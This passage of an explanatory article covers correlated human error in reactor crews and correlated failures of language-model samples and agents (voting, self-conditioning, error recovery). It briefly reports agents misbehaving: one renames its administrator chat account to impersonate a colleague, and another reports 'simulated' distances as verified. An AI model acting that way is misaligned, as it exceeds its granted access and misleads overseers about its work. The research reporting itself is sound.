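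Randomised experiments give conflicting results on how easily a misleading start causes fixation. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a single-centre simulator trial, some participants began with a wrong diagnosis. Those who corrected it and those who kept it were similar in experience, knowledge, personality and the amount of patient history they took. The researchers attribute the difference to circumstances such as whether the participant asked a few specific questions. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a 2025 trial with medical officers, misleading emphasis in the handover did not change how long they took to correctly diagnose an anaesthetic emergency.

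The two trials' results are compatible if people resist a hint better than a stated diagnosis, but the trials also differed in their participants and tasks. In the pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, doctors who anchored on an early feature of the case took longer to reach the right diagnosis. This association is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because a difficult case could cause both the anchoring and the delay. Doctors who work mostly alone differ from a reactor crew with written procedures, so none of these studies gives an error probability for a PRA.

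### How one person's error becomes the crew's

Several people in a control-room crew could notice a mistake, but they have much in common. At Three Mile Island, the operators had learned the same rule about the pressuriser and were looking at the same light, so none of them needed persuading that the system was too full. Psychologists use the term "shared mental model" for the common picture that lets a team coordinate with few words. When that picture is wrong, the team lacks the differences of opinion that might expose the error.

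Talk can spread one person's view of a situation to the rest of a crew. Morrison and colleagues cite the American fighter pilots who shot down friendly Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The lead pilot misidentified them as Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman flew past and replied that he saw two. The leader took this as agreement, although the wingman had not identified the helicopters himself.

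Rank affects who speaks up and whose account the crew accepts. Xiao and colleagues describe how, at Chernobyl in 1986, pressure from the deputy chief engineer passed through the shift foreman to the reactor operator and kept both from voicing concerns. In a list of errors from 37 plant events that Kelly and Boring reproduce, command and control problems account for 14 of the errors that directly triggered an event, and incorrect operator actions, the next largest category, account for seven. The command and control category covers all failures of coordination, though, and the list does not show how many involved a senior person's mistaken diagnosis.

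Xiao and colleagues tried to measure these effects by simulating both accidents with language models. Three models played people of high, medium and low authority, and each read the whole conversation before it replied. For Three Mile Island, the simulated crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 in the real accident. This agreement is weak evidence because the simulation covered only about 150 minutes, followed the historical sequence of events, and included a moderator that secretly steered the models when they recovered in a historically implausible way. The instructions for each role also specified how readily it should defer to authority. Even with these constraints, the Three Mile Island simulation passed only 43.5% of the researchers' realism checks. The researchers also gave Kunder the lowest-ranking role, though he was a superintendent.

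Crews catch misdiagnoses most reliably when someone forms a view separately, whether a newcomer, as Woods found, or a crew member who reads the instruments before hearing the others' conclusion. A newcomer who hears the crew's diagnosis first, like a nurse who is told the dose, is less likely to catch the error. Some organisations appoint a person to argue against the current diagnosis. Better displays can help the whole crew, for example a sensor that shows the relief valve's actual position.

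### Who is in the control room

THERP gives credit for having several people in an emergency but assumes that they influence one another. Swain and Guttmann covered this in the 1980 draft of their handbook. The final 1983 edition lists who is available and how strongly each new arrival depends on the people already there. The technical adviser in the table is an engineer the NRC required plants to provide after Three Mile Island. The last column is an illustration that assumes a basic HEP of 0.1 for each person.

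| Time since the crew recognised the event | Person added | Dependence on those already present | Chance that everyone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reactor operator | – | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | Senior reactor operator | High | 0.055 |
| 5 minutes | Shift supervisor | Low to moderate | 0.008 to 0.013 |
| 15 minutes | Shift technical adviser | Low to moderate for diagnosis and major events; high to complete for detailed operations | 0.0012 to 0.0029 for diagnosis |

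Four independent people would all fail once in 10,000 cases, so dependence raises that rate by a factor of 12 to 29. The pattern is sensible because the two operators work side by side, the supervisor has a broader view, and the adviser knows the physics but would seldom question which switch an operator turns. The handbook gives no credit for anyone who comes later. An analyst also has to check that the adviser can arrive within 15 minutes.

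The model is less convincing for a misdiagnosis. It treats each new arrival as a reviewer of the work of those already there, but a supervisor who announces a diagnosis can mislead the operators who arrived before him. And if all four people rely on the same misleading instrument, having more of them hardly helps. Suppose such an instrument misleads everyone in one event out of a hundred, and the table applies in the rest. The chance that all four fail is then about 0.011 to 0.013, roughly the table's value for three people.

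THERP also has a curve for the chance that the whole crew fails to diagnose an event in time. Its usual values are 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20, 0.001 after 30 and 0.0001 after an hour. These values already account for the whole crew, so an analyst who reduced them for each extra person would count the same people twice. Like the time curve in EPRI's method, this curve describes crews that are slow to reach a diagnosis better than crews that reach a wrong one.

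### One cause behind many errors

THERP's dependence formula describes one failure followed by another. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the injection flow, left the leaking line open and switched off the coolant pumps. All three errors followed from their belief that the reactor had enough water. Cutting the flow did not make them more careless about the line, and the errors would have been just as likely in a different order.

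The formula also raises the HEP only for required actions that the analyst has already listed, so it cannot add errors that are missing from the model. The most damaging error at Three Mile Island was turning off working equipment, which analysts call an error of commission. A PRA that contained only the event "operators fail to start injection" would have counted this safety function as successful at any dependence level, because the pumps had started by themselves.

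Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, describe a long movement in the field towards the conditions that can lead people to take unsafe actions. ATHEANA, which the NRC introduced in 1996, makes those conditions the starting point. Its analysts begin with the accident as operators expect it and have trained for it. They then look for variations, such as a failed sensor or an unusually slow leak, that would make a trained crew's normal response wrong. The method's term for such a combination of plant conditions and human factors is an "error-forcing context". For each context, the probability of an HFE is:

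P(context) × P(unsafe action in that context) × P(no correction in time)

The analysts add up the results for the different contexts. When several actions occur in one accident, they judge each action in the context that the plant's condition and the earlier errors have created, rather than adjusting pairs of HEPs with a dependence level.

In a hypothetical case, a relief valve sticks open with a misleading light in one of every hundred upsets. When this happens, the crew has a 0.5 probability of wrongly stopping injection and a 0.4 probability of failing to close the line in time. Both figures allow for later correction, and the errors are independent given this context. If neither error happens otherwise, the HEPs across all upsets are 0.005 and 0.004. The joint HEP is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.002, because a single stuck valve makes both errors likely. This is 100 times the 0.00002 obtained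 by multiplying the two HEPs.

The approach also separates what plants can measure from what analysts must judge. Maintenance records can show how often a valve sticks, and a simulator can show how crews behave when it does. Its weakness is that it depends on analysts finding the relevant contexts. Before 1979, a team would have had to realise that a leak could make the water level appear to rise, which the Davis-Besse event had already shown. A team that misses the context will underestimate the joint HEP, however carefully it calculates the rest. The search also takes a group of experts much longer than answering the four SPAR-H questions.

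### Can high or complete dependence stand in for a misdiagnosis?

Analysts who use the five levels can reply that they don't need a new method. If they suspect that a misdiagnosis links several actions, they can choose high or complete dependence and get a suitably high joint HEP. To test this, suppose that a crew misdiagnoses an accident with a probability of 0.001 and then fails every required action. A crew with the right diagnosis fails each action independently with a probability of 0.01. The overall HEP of each action is about 0.011, and an analyst who puts that value into THERP's equations gets these joint HEPs:

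| Number of actions | Actual joint HEP | Moderate dependence | High dependence | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0056 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.00025 | 0.0028 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.0010 | 0.00000002 | 0.00009 | 0.011 |

High dependence gives a joint HEP that is about right for five actions, but five times too high for two and more than ten times too low for eight. The actual joint HEP stops falling after the second or third action, because a crew that has failed that often has almost certainly misdiagnosed the accident and will fail the remaining actions too. Under high dependence, each further action still halves the joint HEP, as though the crew had a fresh chance to do something right. Complete dependence correctly keeps the joint HEP flat as actions are added, but the value is 10 or 11 times too high because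 it assumes that a crew that makes any ordinary slip will fail at everything.

The reply therefore works for short groups of actions when an analyst needs only a cautious estimate. It works much better if the analyst first separates the HEP by cause. The analyst can then correctly assume complete dependence for the 0.001 that comes from misdiagnosis and zero dependence for the 0.01 that comes from slips. Some analysts already make this split within an ordinary PRA by giving the shared diagnosis its own HFE, and EPRI's shared event has the same mathematical form.

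The probability of the misdiagnosis still has to be estimated, and ATHEANA's emphasis on context makes this more practical. Observing a one-in-a-thousand misdiagnosis would take thousands of ordinary simulator runs. But if most of that risk comes from a rare instrument fault that misleads half of all crews, researchers can create the fault on purpose and watch 20 crews respond. They would expect about ten to be misled, and could see which of those recovered and who corrected them.

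## Do repeated answers from one language model fail together?

Separate samples from one language model cannot influence one another, but they can still fail together because some questions are hard for that model. In the same way, one faulty instrument can mislead crews in separate simulator runs.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Let θ be the probability that one sample fails on a particular question. Samples on that question are independent, so two of them both fail with probability θ². If we don't know which question will come next, we have to average over all of them. Let E denote this average. One sample then fails with probability *m* = E[θ], and two samples both fail with probability E[θ²], which equals *m*² plus the variance of θ. If failures were also independent after averaging, this probability would be just *m*², so two samples fail together more often than that whenever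 θ varies between questions.

After a first failure, the second sample fails with probability E[θ²]/*m*. After a first success, it fails with probability (*m* − E[θ²])/(1 − *m*). The degree of dependence is the difference between the two, which simplifies to:

*a* = Var(θ)/(*m*(1 − *m*))

*a* is 0 if all questions are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always fails on some questions and never on the others. For two samples, THERP's formula for the conditional HEP holds exactly, with *m* as the basic HEP, even though neither sample copies the other.

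The idea comes from research on critical software, such as flight control, where several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ as the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They prove that separately written programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input, which they consider unlikely. Independence depends only on how much θ varies between inputs, so a low failure rate is no evidence of it. In one of their examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts that rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. They had no measurements of θ and chose its distribution for illustration.

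### Why a chain underestimates repeated failure

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing on any of 90% of questions and an 82% chance on any of the rest. One sample fails 10% of the time. Two samples on the same question both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 0.0676, so a second sample fails after a first with probability 0.676. The variance of θ, the failure probability for a question, is 0.0576, which gives a degree of dependence of 0.64.

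THERP would extend this to more samples by multiplying by 0.676 for each one. The table compares that chain with the correct probability that all samples fail:

| Samples | Independent | THERP chain | Two kinds of question | Smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

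As with the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chain goes wrong because it uses only the most recent result. After two failures, the question has a 99.5% chance of being hard, so a third sample fails with probability 0.82, but the chain still uses 0.676. With ten samples, it underestimates the risk by a factor of almost five.

In the last column, θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the same *m* and *a* as the two kinds of question. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses beta distributions to predict how often at least one of several samples succeeds. The last two columns agree for two samples, but for ten samples they differ by a factor of two, so even the correct *a* does not determine how often many samples all fail. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar objection to an earlier software model that calculated all joint failure rates from pairwise ones.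 To predict the results of many repetitions, an analyst needs to know how common the hardest questions are.

### Measured dependence

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same formula to logs with 10,000 samples per problem from two older Llama-3 models. On GSM8K, which has school-level maths problems, *a* was 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, the values were 0.48 and 0.61 respectively. The smaller model failed on 23% of GSM8K samples. With *a* at 0.47, this means a second sample failed about 59% of the time when the first had failed.

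Bay and Yearick also checked whether anything besides difficulty linked the samples. They compared five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise, and they estimated the remaining correlation at 0.0007.

More capable models can show stronger dependence. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of research and tool use. On the hardest level, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with an *a* of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time with an *a* of 0.63. That level has only 26 questions, so both estimates are rough. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher *a* as a sign of reliability, since the agent's results on each question are more consistent.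 But for the same success rate, a higher *a* also means that a second attempt is less likely to succeed after the first fails.

The value of *a* depends on both the model and the set of questions. In the example above, an analyst who tested only the hard questions would find an *a* of zero, because θ would be 0.82 for all of them, even though the model usually fails them. A value from one benchmark therefore can't serve as a general constant for the model.

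### All attempts or at least one

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines two measures that agent benchmarks use to report repeated attempts: pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all of them do. Dependence lowers the first and raises the second, as it did for the redundant defence and the chain in the opening section. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts. All eight attempts succeeded 25% of the time, but if they were independent, they would all succeed only 2% of the time.

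*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has newer and more detailed data. They gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times from the same starting point. An attempt passed only if it left the company's database in exactly the right state. The last column below is calculated from their standard errors, which, after a correction for having only 20 attempts per task, show how widely success rates vary between tasks.

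| Agent | Success on one attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 0.47 |

Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but they differ greatly in how much the result of a second attempt depends on the first. When a first attempt fails, a second succeeds about 9% of the time for Astra and 30% for Kimi-K3. With two attempts and a way to recognise success, Kimi-K3 would complete 70% of the tasks and Astra 62%. A company that can't check the results would have reason to prefer Astra, because it can find out in advance which tasks Astra reliably completes.

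Most of the tasks that Astra never passed can be solved. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never passed. Twenty failures also don't prove that Astra would always fail, since an agent with a 14% chance of success on each attempt still fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues count crashes and connection errors as failures too, so some failures in the table have nothing to do with the task.

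Smaller studies have found the same pattern. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, ran each task three times. In one of its three categories, Astra got each task either right every time or wrong every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that agents solve two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solve on all three, and presents this as a lack of consistency. But many of the models failed about half of the tasks on all three attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent that solved half of its tasks at least once in three attempts would solve fewer than 1% of them all three times, a drop of more than fiftyfold. The agents are therefore inconsistent, but far less so than if their attempts were independent.

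### When voting stops helping

A user who has no way to recognise the right answer can draw several samples and return the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency or majority voting, although the winner doesn't need more than half the votes. If 30% of samples give the right answer and the other 70% are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that using 40 samples per problem raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

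As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Bay and Yearick measured where this leaves voting:

| Model and problems | One sample right | Majority vote right | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, 10,000 samples | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500, 256 samples | 27% | 45% | 88% |

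For the smaller model, voting stopped improving after about 64 samples. The model gave the right answer in more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes depended on the wrong answers differing from one another.

How much voting helps therefore depends on whether wrong samples give the *same* wrong answer, which *a* doesn't measure. Suppose that all wrong answers to a question agree in the example with two kinds of question. One sample fails 10% of the time and a vote among three fails 9.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent. A vote among five fails slightly more often than a vote among three, at 9.6%. With very many samples, the failure rate returns to 10%, because the vote gets every easy question right and every hard question wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in software, where adding versions can increase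 the failure rate if there are inputs on which more than half of programmers' versions fail.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another. Voting can still improve the overall score if it helps enough on the remaining questions. For example, if voting reduces the chance of success from 20% to zero on two questions and raises it from 40% to 100% on a third, the average rises from about 27% to 33%.

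Agreement between samples is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is approximate because students ran those tests without recording the exact model versions.

### Temperature, wording and reasoning

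Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. At zero, repeated samples are nearly identical, so θ is close to 0 or 1 for every question and *a* is close to 1. Raising the temperature lets the model sometimes answer questions correctly that it would otherwise always fail, but it also causes errors on questions it would otherwise always get right. Whether this improves voting depends on which answers become more common. Bay and Yearick expect that settings which spread the answers more widely will raise the limit on voting. They have published a plan to test this with different temperatures and prompts, but no results.

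Changing the prompt can help when a question is hard only because of its wording. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time with one wording of a question and 10% with another. If a user picks one wording at random and draws two samples with it, both samples fail 41% of the time, compared with 9% if the user draws one sample with each wording. This works only if the wordings mislead the model in different ways, and a user seldom knows that in advance.

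In Ding's study, shuffling the multiple-choice options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from an option's position rather than its content. A user who repeats a question with the options in a fixed order would mistake this shared bias for confidence. Samples from a different model can also add variety, though *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes that models from different companies share wrong answers more often than chance would produce.

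Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested how this affects errors, using two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that let users turn reasoning on or off. Each model answered each of 1,171 maths and multiple-choice problems eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Nothing else about the model changed, so reasoning must have caused any consistent difference.

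Wrong answers were more alike with reasoning on. For the larger model on 500 maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49%. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two models and five sets of problems. It also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make using only problems the model often got wrong in both modes, so the increase is not simply due to reasoning leaving the harder problems unsolved.

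Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than half of its samples, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting. Across eight models on the 500 maths problems, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples that seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set was significantly better than a plain vote.

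### When repetition helps

Repetition works well against random slips. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on each question, for example because it occasionally miscopies a number, a vote among three samples reduces the failure rate to 2.8% or less. A few repeated trials on a sample of questions can show whether the failures are random, in which case they should fall on different questions each time.

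On hard questions, repetition helps only if the user can check answers with something outside the model, such as a test suite for software or a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the example with two kinds of question, ten samples and a perfect test fail 1.4% of the time, compared with 10% for one sample or a large vote. An imperfect test lets some errors through however many samples are available. If it accepts one wrong answer in 20, and the user keeps sampling until it accepts something, the user gets a wrong answer 19% of the time on the hard questions and about 2% of the time overall. The error rate is higher if the wrong samples all give the same answer and the test accepts it.

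A casual look at the result often misses failures in the business tasks of Li and colleagues. Among almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 67% ended normally after the agent had changed something in the database, with no error in the last tool's response. Only a comparison with the correct final state exposed these failures. The benchmark restores the database before each attempt. A company that let an agent try again on live records would first have to undo any wrong refund or booking, so the second attempt would not be a fresh sample of the same task.

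## Do an AI agent's mistakes lead to further mistakes?

Unlike separate samples, the steps of an agent share a context, so an early mistake can affect every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply until the run ended. All 81 turns followed from the false assumption that Alex had received the question, so they are not separate errors.

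### The baseline of independent steps

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls below half after 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Steps don't fail independently if one error makes later errors more likely. If agents notice and repair their mistakes, the formula is too pessimistic.

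### Errors planted in a model's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so a mistake in one turn does not make later turns count as wrong.

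Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

The fall could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Task difficulty cannot explain this further fall, because the researchers set the share of wrong answers.

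Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of its context, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Larger models handled long contexts better but were still affected by errors in their history. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the history contained more errors.

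All these models answered without reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons: the training that teaches these models to reason rewards correct results over likely continuations, and the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context.

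The models' written reasoning never referred to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the context still contained the words and the dictionary, which were all they needed to recalculate the total. An agent that has edited a file or sent a message cannot disregard its earlier actions in the same way. The result shows that reasoning can prevent self-conditioning in a task like this one, but it does not show that a reasoning model will reject a mistake it has to build on.

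Simpler remedies helped less. Ordinary models that were only prompted to write out their steps still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Telling models to check their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Taking a majority vote at each turn helped only slightly, probably because every vote came from a model that had read the same history. Removing old turns from the context did help, but that works only when the latest turns contain all the information the model needs.

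Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025. The test includes no earlier turns with errors, so it tests the first assumption only in its easiest form.

### Carrying an error without making new ones

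A wrong value can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning off. For each record, the model wrote how many records it had processed so far, along with other details such as the sum of two numbers. The count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

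In a second experiment, Serval waited until at least step 100 and then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier lines. All 20 runs carried the extra 10 forward, and none had corrected it about 20 steps later. The count still rose by one each time, so the model made no new mistakes under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, even though every later count was wrong.

This is a different problem from self-conditioning and needs a different remedy. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable in another test, where a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. Serval gave each of these 15 runs one reminder after its first error. Five never returned to the true count, one returned briefly, four recovered but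 later went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed right to the end. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge. With a reminder at every step, none of the 20 runs got the count wrong.

The reminders came from a program that always had the right answer. A real agent would need a trustworthy record outside its own context, such as a database it rechecks before each action. The experiment also used a small model from 2025, so it does not show how newer models behave.

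An agent's error rate can rise during a run because the later steps are harder, and not because of self-conditioning. In Serval's study, the model also had to recognise records that it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards. By design, the longest gaps between repeats occurred only late in a run, which made the later steps harder. The rate still rose, from about 0.001 to 0.013, when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this comparison rests on eight errors.

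### Mistakes that occur together in real runs

Outside such experiments, mistakes also tend to cluster, but the reason is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent that used GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after one failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent. It is also evidence that the edit was hard, and difficulty alone could produce the gap, as it does for separate samples.

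Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed agents and estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are rough estimates from reading notes on each failure, and an agent may repeat a useless search just because it can't come up with an alternative.

A better comparison is between repeated runs of the same task by the same model. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) made this comparison on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require many tools. A tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the task's standard path if the previous call had departed from it. Wang and colleagues accept this as causal evidence.

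Lee's result does not fully establish that one departure causes the next. Holding the model and the task fixed rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but a misleading search result early in a run could still cause both departures. An agent that has left the standard path may also need another unusual call to return, which would count as a second departure even though it is a repair. The planted errors of Sinha and colleagues are stronger evidence of cause and effect, but Lee's result comes from more realistic tasks.

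Wang and colleagues also cite work on predicting early in a run whether an agent will fail. The reported accuracy was based almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions of which would fail were close to chance, so the predictions mostly identified hard tasks.

### Do correlated errors make long tasks harder?

Khanal and colleagues argue that an agent's errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this is consistent with success falling faster on long tasks than *p*ᴺ predicts. Whether correlation has that effect depends on what one holds fixed. The table shows three invented agents on a task of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error on the first step:

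| | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after an error | Average number of errors | No errors | At most one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 37% | 74% |
| Correlated steps, overall error rate still 1% | 0.5% | 50.5% | 1.0 | 60% | 76% |
| Errors lead to errors, successes change nothing | 1% | 50.5% | 2.0 | 37% | 55% |

With the overall error rate fixed, correlation makes a flawless run *more* likely, as for the chains of operator actions in the opening section.

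In the last row, which is closer to self-conditioning, an error raises the later error rate. The chance of a flawless run is still 37%, the same as for independent steps, because it depends only on the error rate before the first error. If the task allows one error, self-conditioning cuts the chance of success from 74% to 55% (last column). It therefore matters most on tasks where the agent could still succeed after its first mistake.

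A run without mistakes is less likely than *p*ᴺ only if the error rate rises before the agent has made any mistake, for example because the context gets longer or the later steps are harder.

Khanal and colleagues' data do not clearly show success falling faster than predicted as tasks get longer. They sort tasks by how long a person would need, and predict a model's success rate on longer tasks by raising its rate on short ones to a power. For Qwen3 30B, the fourth power of 75.8% gives 33.0% on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%. However, eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than this calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, had a predicted success rate of 74% and achieved 85%. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted.

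The exponent is also doubtful, because a task that takes a person longer does not always take an agent more steps. Document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The longer tasks are also different tasks from the shorter ones, so they may be harder at every step.

Khanal and colleagues cite early failures as further evidence. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But this could happen without one error causing another, because the longest tasks may be harder to begin.

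### Unused evidence in failed runs

The damage from a first error depends on whether the agent notices and repairs it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions, and traced the error behind each failure to its origin. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run and became visible only much later. Of these errors, 42% began as wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% as invented facts or results.

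In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. One agent noted that some distances it was checking were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), and some response followed in 34. None fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption, so the same loop returned in another form. A crew fixated on a wrong diagnosis behaves in much the same way.

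The zero is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the earliest error in each whose consequences reached the final failure. This definition excludes any error that an agent fully repaired in time. Their records do contain successful repairs. In 11 runs, they placed the origin of the failure later than human annotators had placed the decisive mistake. In most of these runs, the agent had repaired the mistake that the annotators marked, and a different one caused the failure.

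The annotation is uncertain. Claude, an AI model, did it, with one instance reading each run, and no person has checked a sample. In 59% of the runs that also had human labels, the origin Claude marked was within one step of the human label. Claude also read each run to the end before judging what counted as contradicting evidence, which is much easier to recognise in hindsight.

Some of the failures came from outside the agents. A text search of one set of 58 runs found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original dataset lists some other agent as the cause of most of these 25 failures. A count of how errors spread should exclude such runs or list them separately.

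Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They think an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agent had not used could have caught 74% of the errors, but they have not rerun any task with such a reviewer.

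### What happens after an error

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured recovery directly in *SecondChance*. They had ten open-weight models attempt tasks such as changing a phone plan or managing personal apps, and collected 129 errors that changed the environment. They then restored the environment and the conversation record to their state just after each error, and had 12 models continue from there.

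Each model continued under four conditions. It got no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. A complete recovery means that the agent corrects the error, leaves everything else intact and finishes the task. In customer-service tasks it must also tell the user about the error. The last two columns show the best model, which ran on 75 of the 129 errors:

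| Help | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
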